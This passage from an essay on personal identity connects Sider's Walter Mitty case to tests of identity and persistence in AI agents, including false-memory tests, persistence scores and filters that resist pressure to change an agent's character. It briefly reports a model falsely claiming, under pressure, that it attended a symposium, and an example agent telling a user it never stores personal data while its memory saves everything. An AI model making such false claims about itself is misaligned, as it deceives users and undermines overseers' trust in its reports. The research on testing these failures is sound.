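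The software was tested on generated records of 24 kinds of change. Ten were legitimate, such as learning a fact or forgetting an old conversation. Ten broke the rules, for example by inventing a past event or by presenting an old saved state as if nothing had happened since. The other four lacked evidence. The software gave the correct verdict on all 1,152 test records. The table compares it with three simpler methods on the main part of the test set.

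| Method | Legitimate changes accepted, out of 240 | Rule-breaking changes accepted, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the wording of the old and new states | 189 | 144 |
| Compare the memories in the two states | 240 | 240 |
| Check only the line of descent | 240 | 192 |
| Check all the evidence | 240 | 0 |

The perfect score shows only that the program follows its rules on artificial records, because the correct verdicts came from those same rules. He and Yu did not test any working agents, and they point out that the simpler methods are not serious competitors.

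The test also depends on someone deciding which changes an agent may undergo. One set of rules might let an agent forget its old conversations and still count as a valid continuation of itself, while a stricter set would reject the same change, even though the agent's past is the same in both cases. So the test can show whether a change was legitimate under a given set of rules, but He and Yu don't claim that it settles whether the agents before and after the change are numerically the same.

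### Regret, anticipation and Walter Mitty

Another possible test is how people feel about their earlier and later selves. *Asymmetric personal identity* (Sider, 2018) adapts James Thurber's story about Walter Mitty, a timid man who daydreams of adventure. In Sider's version, Mitty leads a dull suburban life by day and dreams of fighting crime in a cape. Every night he gets up and really does it. At night he remembers his days and his earlier nights, but by day he neither remembers the nights nor knows about them.

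Sider applies two kinds of test:

- A backward-looking test uses the special regret that people feel about their own misdeeds. This regret is appropriate only if one did the thing oneself. Nighttime Mitty can appropriately regret what Daytime Mitty did, so he *was* Daytime Mitty.
- A forward-looking test uses self-interest. If I will be a certain person, I have reason to care about him, and good things that will happen to him are good for me now. Nighttime Mitty gets exactly what Daytime Mitty has always wanted, yet this seems to do Daytime Mitty no good at all. So Daytime Mitty *will not be* Nighttime Mitty.

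The tests give different results because they depend on different relations between earlier and later selves. Memory gives a later self a reason to regard an earlier one as himself, but it gives the earlier self no reason to regard the later one that way. If Daytime Mitty learned that the crime-fighter remembers his day at the office, he wouldn't start to think of the crime-fighter as himself. To regard a later self as himself, an earlier self must be able to anticipate the later one's experiences, form intentions for him to carry out, or fit the later one's deeds into his own life story. Sider thinks Daytime Mitty can do none of these, even after someone tells him what happens at night.

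One might object that Daytime Mitty would certainly care if he heard that someone was going to torture the crime-fighter tonight. Sider thinks Mitty might go to bed a little apprehensive at first, but would stop worrying after enough mornings of waking with no memory of pain. He compares this to the suggestion that some anaesthetics work by erasing the memory of pain, which people find unsettling even though they still pay for the anaesthetics. This won't persuade everyone, since pain that you will forget still hurts at the time. Sider adds that his argument doesn't need the torture case, because the good news about fighting crime is enough.

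His conclusion sounds contradictory, because if *a* is *b* then *b* is *a*. To avoid this, he treats a person as a momentary stage. "I was at the office today" is true if the speaker has a suitable past counterpart who was at the office, and "I will fight crime tonight" is true if he has a suitable future counterpart who does. One stage can be a counterpart of another without the reverse being true. A drawback is that Nighttime Mitty can truly say something as strange as "I am fighting crime, but it was once the case that I would never fight crime."

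Lewis's theory of overlapping persons can't easily produce the same result. If Nighttime Mitty speaks truly about his day at the office, at least one person must include both the day and the night. That person is also speaking when Daytime Mitty says "I will fight crime tonight", so the sentence is at worst neither true nor false. Sider thinks it is plainly false.

These tests would not help Tom tell the two women apart. Suppose Vera insulted him last year, and both women now seem to remember doing it and feel the same pang of regret. If the test is whether a woman feels regret, both pass. If the test is whether her regret is appropriate, Tom must already know who insulted him, which is the circularity Butler identified. Sider identifies this sort of regret by pointing to a familiar feeling, and doesn't define it as regret about one's own past. This keeps the test from being trivial, but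 it doesn't help an examiner decide whose regret is appropriate.

The forward-looking test has a similar problem. Daytime Mitty knows nothing about his nights out, so, leaving aside what he has learned during the days, his decision state could be the same on the evening before his first night out and the evening before his hundredth. Sider accepts that if Mitty were going to die at dawn after a single night of crime-fighting, he could truly say that evening, "I will fight crime tonight." Sider thinks the same statement would be false after many forgotten nights. Whether it is true therefore depends on facts outside the two stages, including how often Mitty has gone out and forgotten about it.

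That makes Sider's account a version of the history view on which the relevant past may leave no trace in the man. Examining Daytime Mitty wouldn't reveal that past. Sider gets his verdict by asking readers to imagine that they are Mitty and then learn the whole story. Learning the story puts the past into Mitty's decision state, and he would react the same way if the story were a lie.

Anticipation is also hard to rely on because philosophers disagree about when people can have it. David Velleman argues that someone who is about to divide into two people can't anticipate the experiences of either, because only her own stipulation would settle whose experiences she was imagining. Sider replies with the case of a woman who has divided many times and remembers waking in a red room about half the time and in a blue room the other half. Before dividing again, she would expect to wake in a recovery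 room and think it 50 per cent likely to be red. Someone dividing for the first time might find it impossible to expect anything, even though the operation is the same. Unless having divided before affects whether someone survives, anticipation in this case reflects what the person is used to.

### What people say about identity

Sider's tests rest on his own judgements, which he expects many readers to share. Psychologists have asked larger numbers of people for theirs. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2014), in *The Essential Moral Self*, reported five experiments on which parts of a mind matter most to identity. People gave the most weight to moral traits, a fair amount to memory, and the least to perception and other basic abilities.

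*Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015) studied people whose relatives had one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often changes a patient's moral behaviour, Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly impairs movement. They perceived the most identity change in relatives with frontotemporal dementia and the least in those with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Damage to moral character was the main predictor of perceived change, while memory loss had no measurable effect.

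This is a problem for the claim that memory theories describe how people ordinarily think. But it doesn't help us decide between the history view and the state view, because these patients' pasts stayed the same while their present states changed. To learn what people think about the past itself, researchers would have to describe two people with the same present state and different histories.

Researchers would also have to word the question carefully. A man who says that his wife "isn't the woman I married" usually means that she has changed a great deal, not that he is married to someone else. Answers about whether a patient still seems like "the same person" may therefore measure similarity, whereas the history view concerns whether she is numerically the same agent.

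A better survey could use the story of Vera and Nell, with separate questions about who promised, who owes Tom a lift and who ought to drive. If 95 per cent of people said that only Vera owes him a lift, and most also said that both should drive, that would be good evidence that people distinguish what someone owes from what she has reason to do. But it would be evidence only about the concepts people use. Parfit knew that most people believe their survival depends on identity, and argued that they were wrong, so a survey confirming that they believe it would not refute his argument.

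Surveys could count against Sider more directly, since he appeals to ordinary judgements as evidence. If nearly everyone who heard the story of Mitty said that the daytime man would be the crime-fighter, Sider would have to explain why they were mistaken.

### Two Maras with one profile

Researchers who build AI agents have a practical reason to want tests of identity, because someone who relies on an assistant for years needs to know whether it is drawing on what they have actually done together or making up something plausible. *The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) examines this with pairs of invented life histories that share a public profile.

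In the main example, Mara A and Mara B are both 30-year-old software engineers from Montana, with the same education, hobbies and personality. Mara A spent her twenties building robots in Seattle and has never been to Asia. Mara B worked on cryptography in Zurich and lived in Kyoto for three years. An examiner asks where Mara found the best matcha when she lived in Japan. A language model given only the shared profile can easily describe a tea shop, which would be a false memory for Mara A. To pass, an agent must recall its assigned history without claiming experiences outside it.

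An agent that has only the profile can't do well on questions like this. Suppose that 70 per cent of the time it says it has lived in Kyoto, and otherwise it denies it. It will be right 70 per cent of the time when it is supposed to be Mara B and 30 per cent when it is supposed to be Mara A, for an average of 50 per cent. Changing the probabilities raises its score for one Mara and lowers its score for the other by the same amount. In general, if *m* histories share a profile and no answer is right for more than one of them, the agent's average score can't exceed 1/*m*.

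The proof doesn't require the profile to be short, so we can replace it with a person's entire decision state and apply the same bound to Vera and Nell. If Tom asks "Did you promise me a lift?", the true answer is "yes" for Vera and "no" for Nell. Because they have the same policy, they will be right half the time on average.

He and Yu ran a small pilot with two pairs of histories and 22 questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Ten of the questions had answers that could fit only one history in each pair. When the models had just the profile, they never gave an answer that fitted only the assigned history. When they also had the history, whether as a complete record, retrieved extracts or a structured summary, they gave such answers in 87.5 to 100 per cent of cases.

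The score of zero is a weak test of the theoretical limit, because an agent that guessed could have reached 50 per cent, but nearly all the models' answers fitted neither history. The other result is encouraging, though two pairs are too few to tell which way of supplying a history works best. The scores also depended heavily on the scoring software. An early version sometimes counted a word in a denial as a claim to remember something. After He and Yu corrected this and other faults, the verdict changed for 69 of 384 answers. They have planned a full test with 50 histories and 10,000 questions but haven't run it.

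Even a model with all the relevant evidence could make a false claim about its past. GPT-5.6 Sol once agreed, under pressure from the questioner, that it had attended a genetics symposium in Chicago that never took place.

The histories set in Seattle and Zurich were fictional, and the models had them only as text in their input. Every model that answered correctly was therefore in Nell's position, with information about a past that wasn't its own. An agent that had built up the same record over ten years would do no better on the test than one that received it a minute ago. The test can show that information about a history is in an agent's decision state and that the agent uses it properly. He and Yu accept that passing doesn't settle any philosophical question about identity.

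### In the record but not in the decision

A test of what an agent can recall may miss what the agent takes into account when it acts. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) defines an agent's identity as the attributes that stay within a set tolerance over a chosen period. If an assistant keeps its name and job for a month while its tone changes by more than the tolerance, its name and job, but not its tone, are part of its identity for that month.

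They propose several ways to measure this. An examiner might tell an agent that its ID number is 2934 and ask for the number several turns later, or compare how the agent describes itself in different sessions. She might also push it off course with a misleading prompt and see how far corrections bring it back. In their first experiments, simulated agents' descriptions of themselves became less like the original prompt as conversations went on.

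One of their measures, which scores how well an agent's self-description persists, doesn't distinguish slight drift from a complete transformation. They divide the change between one session and the next by the largest difference between any two sessions, then subtract the result from 1. Suppose an agent's description moves 1 unit in the same direction after each of the first two of three sessions. The largest difference is 2, so the agent scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. An agent whose description moves 100 units each time also scores 0.5, because the largest difference is then 200.

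*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) raises a more basic problem. A language model has no memory between calls, so the program around it must assemble a new text for each call from instructions, stored notes and documents. Anything missing from that text can't affect the next step. Suppose a travel agent program must spend less than £500 and avoid night trains. Because space is limited, it includes the spending rule in the text at odd-numbered steps and the train rule at even-numbered ones.

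| Step | Spending rule in the text | Train rule in the text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | No |

An examiner who looks at any two consecutive steps will find both rules, one in each. If she asks about each rule while it is in the text, the program can state it correctly. But the text never contains both rules at once, so the program may book a cheap night train.

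Perrier and Bennett turn this into two scores. Weak persistence is the share of periods in which every part of the agent's identity is active at some step. Strong persistence is the share in which all the parts are active at the same step. The travel program scores 100 per cent on the first and zero on the second. The strong score cannot exceed the weak one, because any period that counts towards the strong score also counts towards the weak one. Perrier and Bennett prove these relations and explain how to calculate the scores from a program's logs, but leave measurements on real systems to future work.

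Even the strong score doesn't show whether all the parts are active together when the agent chooses. They might be active together at step 3, while the agent makes its booking at step 5. An examiner can avoid this problem by looking only at the step at which the agent chooses. But over a single step the two scores are always equal, and she is only checking what is in the decision state.

This fits the state view of choice well. Both rules are in the travel program's recent history, but that doesn't help it follow them unless they are also in the text it bases its choice on. The paper's examples also give examiners a reason to distrust what agents report about themselves. In another example, an agent assures a user that it never stores personal data while its memory software is saving the whole conversation.

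The scores do depend on the past in one way. Two programs in the same state now could have different scores for last week if one had all its rules together throughout and the other didn't, and someone could find this difference in their logs. But someone chooses the list of rules that make up the agent's identity before the scoring begins, so a high score can't show that the list was right or that last week's events belong on it.

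### Is a stored trajectory itself a state?

One result seems to show that examining only an agent's present can't be enough. *Selective Rigidity*, by Chakraborty, Srivastava and Nandu, studies agents that have to learn from users without being talked out of their intended character. Selective rigidity is the ability to accept corrections, such as being told that a date is wrong, while resisting pressure to change character, such as a false claim that the agent agreed yesterday to give its character up. The paper proves that a filter can't score more than a small margin above 1/4 if it decides what to let through by looking only at the agent's current output.

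We would expect a limit of 1/4 if the score multiplies the rate of resisting pressure by the rate of accepting corrections. A filter that can't distinguish pressure from corrections and blocks a share *r* of all changes will resist *r* of the pressure and accept 1 − *r* of the corrections. If it blocks 30 per cent, it scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Its score is highest when it blocks half, which gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/4.

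Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that a filter needs information about how the agent has behaved over time. They built one that uses a model of how the agent's identity should develop, and tested it in 70-turn conversations with two sizes of the Qwen2.5-Instruct language model. The comparison covered 245 runs across all methods. Their filter scored 0.260, and a filter that decided at random scored 0.239.

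The experiment doesn't establish that the new filter beats the limit of 1/4, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for its score runs from 0.212 to 0.306. The theorem doesn't depend on this result. The filter was the only method that resisted more than 15 per cent of the pressure while accepting more than 70 per cent of the corrections. But if its score of 0.260 is the product of those two rates, it resisted less than 38 per cent of the pressure.

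The theorem also doesn't show that the past matters over and above the present state. An agent's current output is only a small part of its present state. Suppose an agent says "You're right, I'll change that" in two conversations, once after a sensible correction and once after twenty minutes of bullying. The outputs match, but a filter that reads the stored conversations can distinguish them. So could a filter that kept only a running count of the user's threats. Both filters use information that exists now.

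A stored trajectory is therefore part of a present state, like LaValle's complete list of observations and actions. The theorem shows that a filter's state must include more than the latest output. If someone copied the stored conversation into a second filter that worked the same way, that filter would make the same decisions about the agent, even though it had never monitored the conversation.

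The same copying would defeat the other tests for artificial agents, or at least make them depend on something outside the agent. In the table, the duplicate has the same decision state as the original agent but a different past.

| Test | What the examiner uses | Could the duplicate pass? |
|---|---|---|
| He and Yu's test with shared profiles | Answers to questions about a history | Yes |
| He and Yu's test of changes | Both states and the records of the change | Only if it also has copies of the authorised records |
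| Perrier and Bennett's persistence scores | Logs of what was active at each step | Yes, if its logs show the same pattern |
| Chakraborty and colleagues' test of rigidity | Which changes the agent accepts and resists | Yes |

A log is only evidence of a past. Someone can forge one, or copy a true log into an agent whose past it doesn't describe. Signatures and independent witnesses make this harder, and Tom would be wise to trust his phone company over either woman's memory. Like a historian, though, he can study the past only through evidence that exists now. If he doubts a record, he can check it against another one. But if he had a complete and accurate account of everything both women have ever done, and still wondered whether Vera's promise in March is part of what makes her Vera, no further record could settle the question.
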